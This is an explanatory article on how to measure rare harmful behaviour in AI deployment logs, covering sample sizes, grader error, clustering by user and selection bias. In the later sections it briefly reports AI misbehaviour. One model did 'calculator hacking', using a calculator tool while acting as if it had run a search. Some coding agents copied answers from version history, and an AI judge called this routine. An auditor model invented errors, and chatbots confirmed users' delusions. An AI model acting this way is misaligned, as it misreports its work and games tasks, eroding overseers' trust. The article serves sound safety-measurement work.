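# Finding rare harmful behaviour in the logs of deployed AI systems

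## What deployment logs are and why small audits miss rare harm

Companies that run AI systems for the public keep deployment logs, which record what users sent to a system and what the system answered or did. Engineers use these logs to trace faults and control costs. Safety researchers now also read them to learn how often a system does something harmful, and in what circumstances.

Auditors need large logs because many harms are rare. A chatbot might confirm a user's delusion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Someone who reads a few hundred conversations will probably see no such case, but if enough people use the chatbot, there will be tens of thousands of cases a day.

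### What a log holds

A chatbot's log records conversations, each made up of a series of turns. A turn is one message by the user or one reply by the system. The operator can store the time, the model version and an account identifier with the text. Some products also collect user ratings, such as through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot.

An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages, so its log has to hold more than a chatbot's. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a design for a database of agent records, sorts the entries into four roles: the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, the user's input, the model's responses, and the results that tools return. The log should also include the settings, such as the model, the tool versions and the sampling temperature (which controls how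 random the output is). *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging methods partly by what they record. One method may keep the arguments and result of each tool call, while another keeps only timings and cost. Some keep the reasoning that the model wrote out, or the permissions that the agent held. An operator who stored an agent's actions but not its permissions may later be unable to tell whether the agent overstepped its authority.

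The unit of analysis depends on who built the product. Outside firms build agents on Anthropic's public API (the interface through which their software calls the model), and there Anthropic sees single tool calls that it cannot reliably join into sessions. In Claude Code, its own programming agent, it can follow the work from start to finish. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the API data cover thousands of customers, while the Claude Code data give a detailed view of one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Neither source shows what happened in the world afterwards. Anthropic cannot tell whether anyone executed the financial trades that Claude ordered through the API, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts there were tests.

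### Adding labels and variables afterwards

Raw logs don't record which replies are harmful, so someone has to add labels. A label is a judgement about a record, such as whether a reply contains a given harm and how severe it is. If the log is a table with one row per conversation, the label is a new column. People can label a few hundred rows. For a million rows, researchers use a grader, which is a language model prompted with written criteria to assign labels. They often add screening, a quick first pass that decides which records go to a slower, more accurate grader.

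In the agent study, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and again for autonomy. These scores added information that the operator had not recorded when the calls were made.

Other new columns record things that involve no judgement of harm, such as a conversation's language, topic or number of turns. With both kinds of column, a researcher can check whether a harm is concentrated in long conversations or in one language. If the definition of the harm turns out to be poor, the researcher can rewrite it and label the same conversations again, as long as they still exist (Anthropic keeps Claude.ai conversations only for a limited period).

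Some harms are hard to label because the logs contain too little information. Whether an affectionate reply harms a user depends on that user's circumstances and perhaps on many earlier exchanges, and the operator's records do not show the outcome. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft therefore label eight behaviours that are visible in the reply itself, including claiming to have emotions and presenting the system as a substitute for human relationships. Prevalence usually means the share of turns, conversations or users affected by a harm. Studies of this kind instead measure the prevalence of behaviour that could lead to harm, and readers can easily miss the difference when the figure is quoted elsewhere.

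### Audits, provoking tests and logs

The oldest way to check a system is to have people read a small sample of what it wrote. They can notice a failure that nobody had put on a list, or see that an alarming sentence comes from a shared joke. But reading is slow. In the Microsoft study, a single annotator provided all the human labels, covering 644 responses.

Many failures are easier to produce on purpose than to find in logs. Before release, developers can run a test set of prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, under controlled conditions and without exposing any users. When a single occurrence of a harm would be a catastrophe, this is plainly better than waiting for a case to appear in the logs.

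A test designed to provoke a behaviour cannot measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. Akpinar and colleagues wrote prompts to bring out their eight behaviours, collected 47,062 responses from three models and found that 2.7% of the 373,873 resulting labels were positive. That share would have risen or fallen with the harshness of the prompts, and they state that the corpus is not intended to estimate prevalence in natural conversations. Such tests also require knowing in advance what to look for. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) gives this limitation as a reason for grouping real conversations by theme instead. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

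Changes in test scores can be a poor guide to changes in the rates of misbehaviour in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new OpenAI model. The first used real user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The second was replay, which takes a conversation prefix (a logged conversation cut off just before one of the system's replies) and generates the next reply with a different model. For the kinds of content whose rate in use then changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts gave the right direction 54% of the time, which is close to chance, while replay on a representative sample gave it 92% of the time. The gap is wide, though the percentages are based on a small number of categories.

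Unlike a test designed to provoke failures, a large sample of real use can provide an estimate of the share of bad replies in the traffic it came from, because nobody selected the prompts for difficulty. Williams and colleagues observe that representative sampling largely reduces the problem of coverage to two more tractable ones: collecting enough conversations and having a method sensitive enough to find the failures in them. Without replay, however, the evidence arrives only after users have encountered the harm. Outsiders also seldom get to see private logs.

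### The chance of seeing no case

How many conversations are enough follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a harm occurs in a share p of conversations and that a researcher draws n of them independently and at random. Each one is free of the harm with probability 1 - p. The chance that all of them are free of it, so that the researcher sees nothing, is

(1 - p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the researcher needs the chance of seeing none, (1 - p)^n, to fall to 5%, where p is the share of conversations that contain the harm and n is the number of records sampled. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is very nearly -p, so n is about 3/p. The researcher therefore needs about 300 records for a harm that occurs in one conversation in a hundred, and about 30,000 for a harm that occurs in one in ten thousand.

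*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, reports severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. The label covers replies that confirm delusional beliefs or supply fabricated information. An audit of 500 conversations would contain 0.38 such cases on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99924^500, or about 68%. That chance falls to 47% with 1,000 conversations, 22% with 2,000 and 5% with about 3,900.

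If an audit of 500 conversations finds any harm, it will overestimate the rate, because even one case in 500 is 0.2%, more than two and a half times the true rate. An audit of 3,900 would yield about three cases on average, which is enough to establish that the harm exists but far too few to show which users or topics it affects.

At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000 cases daily. Sharma and colleagues do this calculation themselves and call the assumed volume conservative. The calculation assumes that a rate from one week of Claude traffic applies to another product, and the label marks a potential for distorted belief, without confirmation that anyone came to believe anything false. Still, if such a chatbot did produce 76,000 cases a day, a careful team reading 500 of its conversations per audit would find none in two audits out of three.

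Drug safety has the same problem, since trials are often too small to reveal rare side effects. If a trial of n patients shows no case of a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. For a clean audit of 500 conversations, the limit is 0.6%, which would be 600,000 cases a day at 100 million conversations a day. The limit is a poor estimate of the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using it to assign frequencies can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are, and in the example here the limit is about eight times the true rate.

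The formula assumes that sampled turns are independent and that the reader recognises every case, but real audits often break both assumptions. Akpinar and colleagues found that their flagged behaviours cluster within conversations, so 500 turns from 50 conversations give much less information than 500 turns from 500 conversations. If readers catch only 80% of cases, p becomes 0.8p in the formula and the required sample size rises from about 3,900 to about 4,900. Advice for interpreting drug trials also applies to audits that find no harm. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed for how long.

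Large samples can reveal much rarer behaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used roughly 100,000 conversations. By the 3/p rule, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 0.003%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so tests miss failures even when the test queries perfectly resemble real ones. To get more out of a small sample, Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that the model's answer to each query shows the bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their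 misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method is useful when the harm is already defined and the model can be queried repeatedly, but a log holds only one answer to each message, and auditors can't estimate the probability of a harm nobody has thought of yet.

### Imperfect labels and a log that is not a random sample

With a million conversations and a grader to label them, cases are no longer scarce, but the labels are imperfect and the log is not a random sample of use. Invented counts show how large both problems are. Suppose 760 of the million conversations are truly harmful, the same 0.076%, and the grader's stated accuracy looks excellent.

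| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly harmful | 684 | 76 | 760 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,241 | 999,240 |
| Total | 1,683 | 998,317 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful records that a labelling procedure flags, here 684 of 760, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless records that it leaves unflagged, here 99.9%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are truly harmful, here 684 of 1,683, or 41%. Most flags are false because there are more than 1,300 harmless records for every harmful one, so even an error rate of one in a thousand produces more false flags than true ones. Anyone who took the flagged share of all records as the prevalence would report 0.17%, more than twice the true figure.

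Precision therefore depends on how common the harm is among the records. On a test set in which half the records are harmful, the same grader has a precision of 99.9%. This can mislead researchers when they validate graders, because a uniform sample small enough for people to label contains almost no harmful records. Akpinar and colleagues avoided uniform sampling for that reason and chose their 644 responses to include enough positives. They acknowledge that the resulting 92.4% agreement between grader and human applies to that sample, not to ordinary replies in general. To estimate a population figure, researchers can divide the records into groups called strata, sample each group at its own rate, and weight the results accordingly.

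Selection bias is the error that arises when the chance of a conversation being recorded or sampled is related to the harm being measured. Suppose half of the 760 harmful conversations, but only a tenth of the harmless ones, take place in a private mode that leaves no record. The log then holds 899,696 conversations, of which 380 are harmful. A perfect grader that reads all of them will report a rate of 0.042%, little more than half the true rate. Reading more of the same log does not correct this error.

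Real logs have gaps of this kind. Williams and colleagues used a sample of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that excluded users who had not allowed the use of their data for model improvement, all Temporary Chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and any conversation with a file attached. They describe their rates as most representative of the conversations that remained after this filtering.

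## Choosing what to count and how many records to examine

Even with a complete log, the rate of harm depends on whether the researcher divides by the number of turns, conversations or users over some period. This choice can change the rate by a factor of ten or more, and it affects how many records the researcher needs.

### Turns, conversations and users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show three signs of distress. It gives each estimate both as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages.

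| Sign | Weekly active users | Messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user rates are three to seven times the message rates because one flagged message is enough to count a person for the week, and most of that person's other messages are about something else. For psychosis or mania, the message rate is a seventh of the user rate, so the average affected user sends a seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. OpenAI doesn't give the number of messages per user, but if the average were 21 a week, affected users would send an average of three flagged messages a week.

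The same division doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI defines the user and message counts differently. It counts users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of planning or intent, but it counts messages with explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent. The user rate would probably be higher than 0.15% under the broader definition.

A rate per user also depends on the period it covers. Suppose that 0.15% of a fixed group show a sign each week. The yearly rate is still 0.15% if they are the same people every week, but it is 1 - 0.9985^52, or 7.5%, if each week's cases are a fresh random draw from the whole group. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the weekly rates to roughly 800 million weekly users and estimated that 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidality. Multiplying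 those totals by 52 would not give a yearly number of people, because it could count the same person more than once.

These figures describe what users wrote. To measure how well the system responded, a researcher might divide the number of bad replies by the number of messages that called for care. If ChatGPT mishandled 1% of the messages with suicidal indicators, the failures would make up 0.0005% of all messages, or one in 200,000. A researcher would use the 1% to judge whether the product is safe for a person in crisis, and the 0.0005% to plan how many records to read. OpenAI reports that an update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fall short of its standards in these areas, but it doesn't give the rates in ordinary traffic before or after the update.

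Akpinar and colleagues labelled single replies partly because developers directly control them, and partly to limit how much sensitive user text anyone has to annotate. They propose adding up the labels over longer stretches of conversation to catch behaviour that becomes worrying only when repeated. The rate of harmful turns is good for comparing two versions of a model. To learn how many users a harm affects, the researcher has to sample users and collect all their conversations from the period, because a 1% random sample of conversations will nearly always miss the harmful conversation of a user who had only one.

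### Heavy users

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in a month. Ten of them have 100 conversations each, and the other 990 have two each. The ten heavy users supply 1,000 of the 2,980 conversations in the log, so 1% of users account for about 34% of the log. On average, about a third of the conversations in a random sample will come from those ten people.

Now suppose 100 of the conversations are harmful. They might come from five heavy users with 20 each, or from 100 light users with one each.

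| | Five heavy users, 20 cases each | 100 light users, one case each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of conversations that are harmful | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of users affected | 0.5% | 10% |
| Average of users' own rates | 0.1% | 5% |

The two columns have the same conversation rate, but the harm affects 20 times as many people in one as in the other. Averaging each user's rate gives every user equal weight, regardless of how much they use the product.

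A sample of conversations over-represents heavy users, who can differ from other users in more than how often they use the system. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that most users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot were active on few days, with a long tail of very active ones. The active users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks, and they differed from other users even early on. Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 1,000 random conversations a day to describe overall use. To follow individuals, they ran a second sample of about 250 users at each level of activity, from one active day to 50 or more, and included all their conversations. This second sample deliberately contains far more heavy users than a random draw would, so estimating a rate for all users from it would require weights.

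Some logs don't identify users reliably. Hicke and Tomlinson also analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT models, where a scrambled internet address has to stand in for the user. They removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, because an office or school could otherwise have been counted as one very active user. Those addresses were under 0.2% of the total but held 677,000 conversations, about 21% of the data.

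Harm-related behaviour can also be concentrated in a small number of users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran classifiers for emotional use over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number in the top tenth triggered classifiers in more than 50% of their conversations.

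### Repeated records from one user

Like turns from one conversation, conversations from one user give less information than the same number from different users, because people have habits. Someone who sought confirmation of a delusion on Monday is likelier than a stranger to seek it on Tuesday. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 when records from one user are no more alike than records from different users, and 1 when they always agree. If every user supplies m records, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than it would be for independent records by a factor called the design effect:

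1 + (m - 1)ρ

Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports an extreme case. Researchers planted a flaw in each of 24 medical prediction models. A language model searched each one in three separate runs and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs. The three runs on a given model always agreed, so ρ was 1, the design effect was 3 and the effective sample size was 24. The 95% interval for the success rate was 80% to 99%. Treating the runs as independent would have given about 88% to 99%.

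When users supply different numbers of records, m should be the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts. In the example of 1,000 people, m is 34.9, although the average user has only three conversations. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 4.4, so the 2,980 conversations provide about as much information as 680 independent ones, and the interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all the conversations were independent. Using the average of three for m would give a design effect of only 1.2.

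For a rare harm, the design effect is roughly one plus the average number of other cases in the same user's records as each case, beyond those expected by chance. Akpinar and colleagues found strong clustering in 6,237 replies from 705 conversations, where a flagged behaviour was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to recur in the next reply. But if the usual rate were 1%, even the higher figure would mean that the behaviour recurred in the next reply only about 7% of the time. The loss of information depends on how many records each user contributes as well as on this ratio.

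A researcher who doesn't want to estimate ρ can resample by user. From a log of 1,000 users, a program draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and takes all of each user's conversations. It calculates the rate, repeats the draw a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the version where five heavy users hold all 100 cases, this gives an interval of about 0.8% to 5.8% around the rate of 3.4%. A formula that treats the conversations as independent gives 2.8% to 4.1%, which is far too narrow because the rate depends heavily on whether a few people happen to be in the data. Resampling is also less reliable when so few users are affected, because it can only draw users already in the log. If the log contains no cases, every draw gives a rate of zero.

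### Seeing one case, seeing a pattern, estimating a rate

The number of records needed depends on what the researcher wants to learn. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a researcher must examine about 3/p records, where p is the rate of the behaviour. One case can show that a failure is possible, but it could be a fluke or a labelling mistake. To recognise a pattern, such as a model making the same false claim to many users, the researcher needs several cases to compare. Ten is a reasonable number, though there is no mathematical reason to choose exactly ten.

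A sample expected to contain ten cases of the behaviour will contain fewer than ten 46% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least ten, the expected count must be 15.7, so the researcher needs to sample about 15.7/p records, where p is the fraction of records that contain the behaviour.

Estimating a rate within a stated margin takes many more. The familiar 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and it breaks down for rare harms. With three cases in 3,900 conversations it runs from -0.01% to 0.16%, and with no cases its width is zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate, q, would lie within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from p instead of from q. Solving for p gives the two limits:

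[q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 - q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of records and z is 1.96. For three cases in 3,900, the Wilson interval is 0.026% to 0.23%, so the upper limit is about nine times the lower. For 76 cases in 100,000, which is nearly the same rate, the interval is 0.061% to 0.095%.

With that many cases, the simpler formula gives nearly the same width, so it can be used for planning. Estimating a rare rate p to within 20% of its value takes about 96 cases, or 96/p records. Estimating it to within 10% takes four times as many.

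| Aim | True rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one case, with 95% probability | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| At least ten cases, with 95% probability | 1,600 | 15,700 | 157,000 |
| Rate to within a fifth of its value | 9,500 | 96,000 | 960,000 |

These numbers assume independent records. For the last row, the researcher should multiply the number of conversations by the design effect, so a design effect of 4.4 would raise 96,000 conversations to more than 420,000. It is usually better to sample more users and take fewer conversations from each.

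### OpenAI's threshold for unnamed failures

The calculation is harder when the researcher doesn't know what failure to expect. Before inspecting data from a new model's release, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no novel kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate. They had to work out the lowest rate for which an audit that found no such behaviour would count as evidence.

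They assume that the audit will recognise any novel type that appears at least ten times in the sample. For a type with true rate θ in a sample of N records, the number of appearances, K, follows a binomial distribution. The audit can miss the type only if K is below ten, and the probability of that is

Pr(K < 10) = the sum, for k from 0 to 9, of C(N, k) θ^k (1 - θ)^(N - k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k records out of N.

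There may be several novel types, and having more of them can raise the chance of missing at least one. Williams and colleagues allow for at most ten and want the probability of missing any of them to be no more than 5%. That probability is never greater than the sum of the probabilities of missing each type, so it is enough to keep each of those at or below 5%/10, or 0.5%. The threshold is the smallest θ for which Pr(K < 10) is at most 0.5%.

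For such a small θ, the binomial is almost exactly a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count, Nθ. The probability of fewer than ten appearances falls to 0.5% when the expected count is 20. With N at about 700,000,

θ = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0000286

This is 0.00286%, or one record in 35,000. The threshold is nearly seven times the rate at which the same sample would probably contain at least one case.

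The limit of ten types has little effect on the threshold, which would rise only to about 0.0034% if the limit were 100 types. The number of appearances needed to recognise a type has a much larger effect. If auditors needed 100 appearances, the threshold would be about 0.018%. How they define a type also matters, since they would miss a failure that appears 18 times if they treated it as two unrelated oddities with nine appearances each.

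The formula also assumes that the records are independent. Suppose instead that a failure affects only certain users and that each contributes five cases to the sample. Two such users are enough to reach ten cases, but the sample must contain 7.4 of them on average for the chance of getting fewer than two to fall to 0.5%. That is an average of 37 cases, which nearly doubles the threshold, to 0.0053%.

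Williams and colleagues count failures per reply, and the threshold looks less strict when converted to the share of users affected. If a typical user received 50 replies a week and failures occurred at random, a failure rate just below the threshold would affect about 0.14% of users each week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be more than a million people.

### Would the audit recognise ten cases?

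The weakest part of the derivation is the assumption that a behaviour is certain to be recognised if it appears ten times. Williams and colleagues found no novel type in the release they tested. As evidence that their audit works, they offer one earlier discovery, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. They call this evidence limited because it comes from a single, relatively common behaviour. In the two later models for which they list rates, calculator hacking occurred in 11 and 35 of every 100,000 replies, four and twelve times the threshold.

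Missing cases at random only raises the threshold, which would double to 0.0057% for an auditor who notices half of them. But no sample is large enough if the auditor mistakes this kind of failure for normal behaviour. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports such a case. Some coding agents had looked up the correct answer in a project's version history instead of solving the problem. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, called this "a routine investigation step", and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

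Other audits suggest that repeated searches often miss the same problems. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), three Claude models each made three attempts to find 47 real errors in the rules and documents that guide coding agents. The average attempt found between 26% and 50% of them, depending on the model. All nine attempts missed 12 of the errors, when fewer than one would be expected if every error were equally easy to find and the misses were independent. The percentages don't carry over to chat logs, because the models were looking for outdated statements in documents, but the result is a good reason to doubt that repeating a search is enough to ensure that a problem is found.

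Developers can test an audit by planting known failures, but this may overstate how well the audit finds real ones. In the same study, the models found 65% to 83% of planted errors, a much higher share than they found of real errors. Detection also depends on how much an auditor reads at once. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find planted errors in documents. It found 50% when given one document at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported errors that did not exist.

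Using several different models as auditors helps somewhat. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compared automated audits with 24 issues that human experts had corrected in a set of test tasks. The best single model identified 13 of the 24 exactly, and five models together identified 20.

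## How logged use differs from a random sample of use

In a random sample, the researcher knows each conversation's chance of selection, but in a deployment log that chance depends on which product someone used, which settings they chose and what they or the operator later deleted. Any of these can be connected with harm and so cause selection bias.

### Where records drop out

A researcher can count a chatbot's harmful reply only if the study covers that product, the operator stored the conversation and is allowed to use it for research, the record still exists at the time of the analysis, and the research software can process it.

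Choosing which products to study excludes a lot of use. Williams and colleagues left out enterprise accounts, API traffic, Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), OpenAI's employees and every model except the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 series. Anthropic also excluded business customers, including those with zero-retention agreements, from its Clio analysis of Claude.ai.

Users' choices also kept some conversations out of the OpenAI study, which excluded Temporary Chats and conversations from users who had opted out of model training. Someone might open a Temporary Chat because the subject is suicide or a crime, or because they are borrowing a colleague's laptop. The study gives no rate of harm for these chats, so readers can't tell whether leaving them out raises or lowers the result.

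An operator may also block some requests before they reach the model. If it logs only the requests that get through, the logs will omit the blocked attempts at misuse, and the same model will look better behaved behind a strict filter than behind a lax one.

Other records disappear later. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) excluded deleted conversations and accounts that users had deactivated or OpenAI had banned. This probably matters little for the share of messages about cooking, but it would matter a great deal in a study of misuse, since misuse is a reason for banning people. It could even create a false trend. People who misused a chatbot a year ago have had more time to be banned than people who did so last week, so older months would appear to contain less misuse than recent ones.

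Technical limits also remove records. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't handle them, so their rates leave out any case where ChatGPT misread an uploaded medical report or contract.

The exclusions in the two OpenAI studies overlap only partly. "Not listed" in the table means that the study doesn't mention the exclusion, but some of those records may still be missing.

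| Left out | Williams and colleagues | Chatterji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out of model training | Yes | Yes |
| Business customers | Enterprise | Business, Enterprise and Education |
| Temporary Chats | Yes | Not listed |
| OpenAI employees | Yes | Not listed |
| Conversations with attachments | Yes | Not listed |
| Users who give their age as under 18 | Not listed | Yes |
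| Deleted conversations | Not listed | Yes |
| Deactivated or banned accounts | Not listed | Yes |
| People who were not logged in | Not listed | Yes |

Researchers lose more records when they sample and analyse. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. A message in a 50-message conversation was therefore a tenth as likely to be chosen as one in a five-message conversation, so a harm that develops late in long conversations would be under-represented unless the researchers weighted for length. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) wanted to follow how people's habits develop, so they dropped users with three or fewer sessions, which removed 34% of the 211,414 sessions they started with. To protect privacy, Anthropic's Clio discards groups of similar conversations that come from too few accounts,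 but this can also hide a harm that affects only a few people.

A record can also enter a dataset because of what happened in it, as when a dataset contains only conversations that users rated or reported. If users rate 1% of harmless conversations and 3% of harmful ones, a harm with a true rate of 0.1% will appear in about 0.3% of the rated conversations. This kind of selection can also distort trends. Sharma and colleagues saw potentially disempowering conversations become more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they caution that a change in who gives feedback might explain the increase.

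Whether an exclusion causes an error depends on what the researcher claims. Leaving out the API causes no error in an estimate for ChatGPT, but it does if someone applies that estimate to OpenAI's models in general. People use different products in very different ways. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, which they contrast with an earlier estimate of 33% for work-related Claude conversations. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the fact that the earlier study included only queries that might involve an occupational task.

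### The size of the error

A short formula gives the error that selective logging causes. For each use of the system, let h be 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let s be its chance of being logged. Write E for the average over all uses, logged or not. The true rate of harm is E[h]. In a large log, the rate is very nearly E[hs]/E[s], because each use contributes in proportion to its chance of being there. Subtracting the true rate gives

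E[hs]/E[s] - E[h] = (E[hs] - E[h]E[s]) / E[s] = Cov(h, s) / E[s]

The covariance, Cov(h, s), is positive if harmful uses are more likely than others to be logged and negative if they are less likely. If they are equally likely to be logged, the covariance is zero and the log gives the right rate of harmful use, even if it covers only a small share of all use.

The rate of harmful use in the log divided by the true rate equals the average chance of logging among harmful uses divided by the average chance among all uses. If the log contains 30% of harmful conversations and 60% of all conversations, its rate of harmful use will be half the true rate.

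Now suppose that an operator logs 60% of use and finds harm in 0.05% of it. The other 40% consists of private chats and excluded accounts, and harm is five times as common there, at 0.25%. The true rate is

0.6 × 0.05% + 0.4 × 0.25% = 0.13%

The formula gives the same result. Here s is 1 for logged uses and 0 for the rest, so E[s] is 0.6 and E[hs] is 0.6 × 0.0005, or 0.0003. The covariance is 0.0003 - 0.0013 × 0.6 = -0.00048. Dividing by 0.6 gives an error of -0.0008, or -0.08 percentage points, which is the difference between 0.05% and 0.13%. The log covers 60% of the use and contains 23% of the harm.

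### Why more records do not help

The formula does not depend on how many records the researcher reads. In the example, a larger sample from the same log gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number, 0.05%. The table shows the 95% Wilson interval when exactly 0.05% of the records are harmful.

| Records read | Harmful | 95% interval | Includes the true 0.13%? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 4,000 | 2 | 0.014% to 0.18% | Yes |
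| 100,000 | 50 | 0.038% to 0.066% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.046% to 0.055% | No |

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) describes the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." When records are not a random sample, adding more of them narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias. The interval from 4,000 records is wide enough to show that the answer is uncertain, but the interval from a million is narrow and excludes the true value by a wide margin.

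Meng writes the error of a sample average as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 - f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the data include, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the data. When s is either 0 or 1, this is the covariance formula in another form. It is exact and needs no assumption about how the records were collected. The number of records appears only through f, so a million records count for much less if they come from a billion uses than from two million.

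Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large online survey, he estimated a correlation of about -0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. With that correlation, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In a tied race, the correlation would be this size if 0.95% of Trump supporters and 1.05% of everyone else responded. Trump's share of the sample would then be 47.5% instead of 50%, with a conventional margin of error below 0.1 points.

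In the logging example, ρ is -0.027, and an estimate from the entire log has the same mean squared error as one from a random sample of about 2,000 conversations. Correlations with a rare event are always small, so a ρ this close to zero can still matter. Meng gives a bound that implies ρ could not fall below -0.044 here, even if the log missed every harmful conversation. Researchers should therefore ask what fraction of harmful uses the log catches, which is easier to interpret.

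If ρ stays the same, logging 80% of use instead of 60% reduces the error by 39%, and logging all use eliminates it. A large, flawed dataset can also be more accurate than a small survey. Meng compares data covering 80% of a population with a 1% survey to which 60% of people respond. The larger dataset is more accurate unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If it covers only half the population, the limit is about 13 times. However, nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone, because the data includes only people who were recorded.

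Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination later provided a clear test, because official counts showed the true uptake. According to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), two very large surveys overestimated uptake by double digits despite efforts to limit selection bias. A smaller poll, with about 1,000 responses per wave, used more careful selection. A discussion on a statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), attributes the false confidence to error bars that include only sampling error when they should include all sources of error.

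*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the designers of one of the large surveys, agrees that size doesn't solve every problem but objects to judging a survey by a single number. Meng's correlation doesn't show whether a survey is good for tracking trends, and it ignores errors other than selection, which for a log would include a grader's mistakes. The reply estimates that the survey's effective sample size for deciding how to divide resources between places is thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) also concludes that such surveys can help reveal relative patterns, even when they get the overall rate wrong.

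Logs can give the right ratio between two groups' rates of harmful conversations, even when both rates are wrong, if selection is equally strong in both groups. Suppose that harmful conversations are half as likely as others to be logged, both in English and in Spanish. Both measured rates will be about half the true ones, and the ratio between them will be right. If Spanish speakers use private mode for sensitive subjects much more than English speakers do, the ratio will be wrong too. Equal selection is a weaker requirement than no selection at all, but it is still hard to check.

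### Variation over time

A log also covers particular weeks, and use changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues calculated rates for successive GPT-5 models from these samples:

| Model | Dates | Conversations |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
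| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

More than half of the 1.3 million conversations come from two weeks in March, so a rate calculated from all of them would mostly reflect those two weeks, not the full period from August to March.

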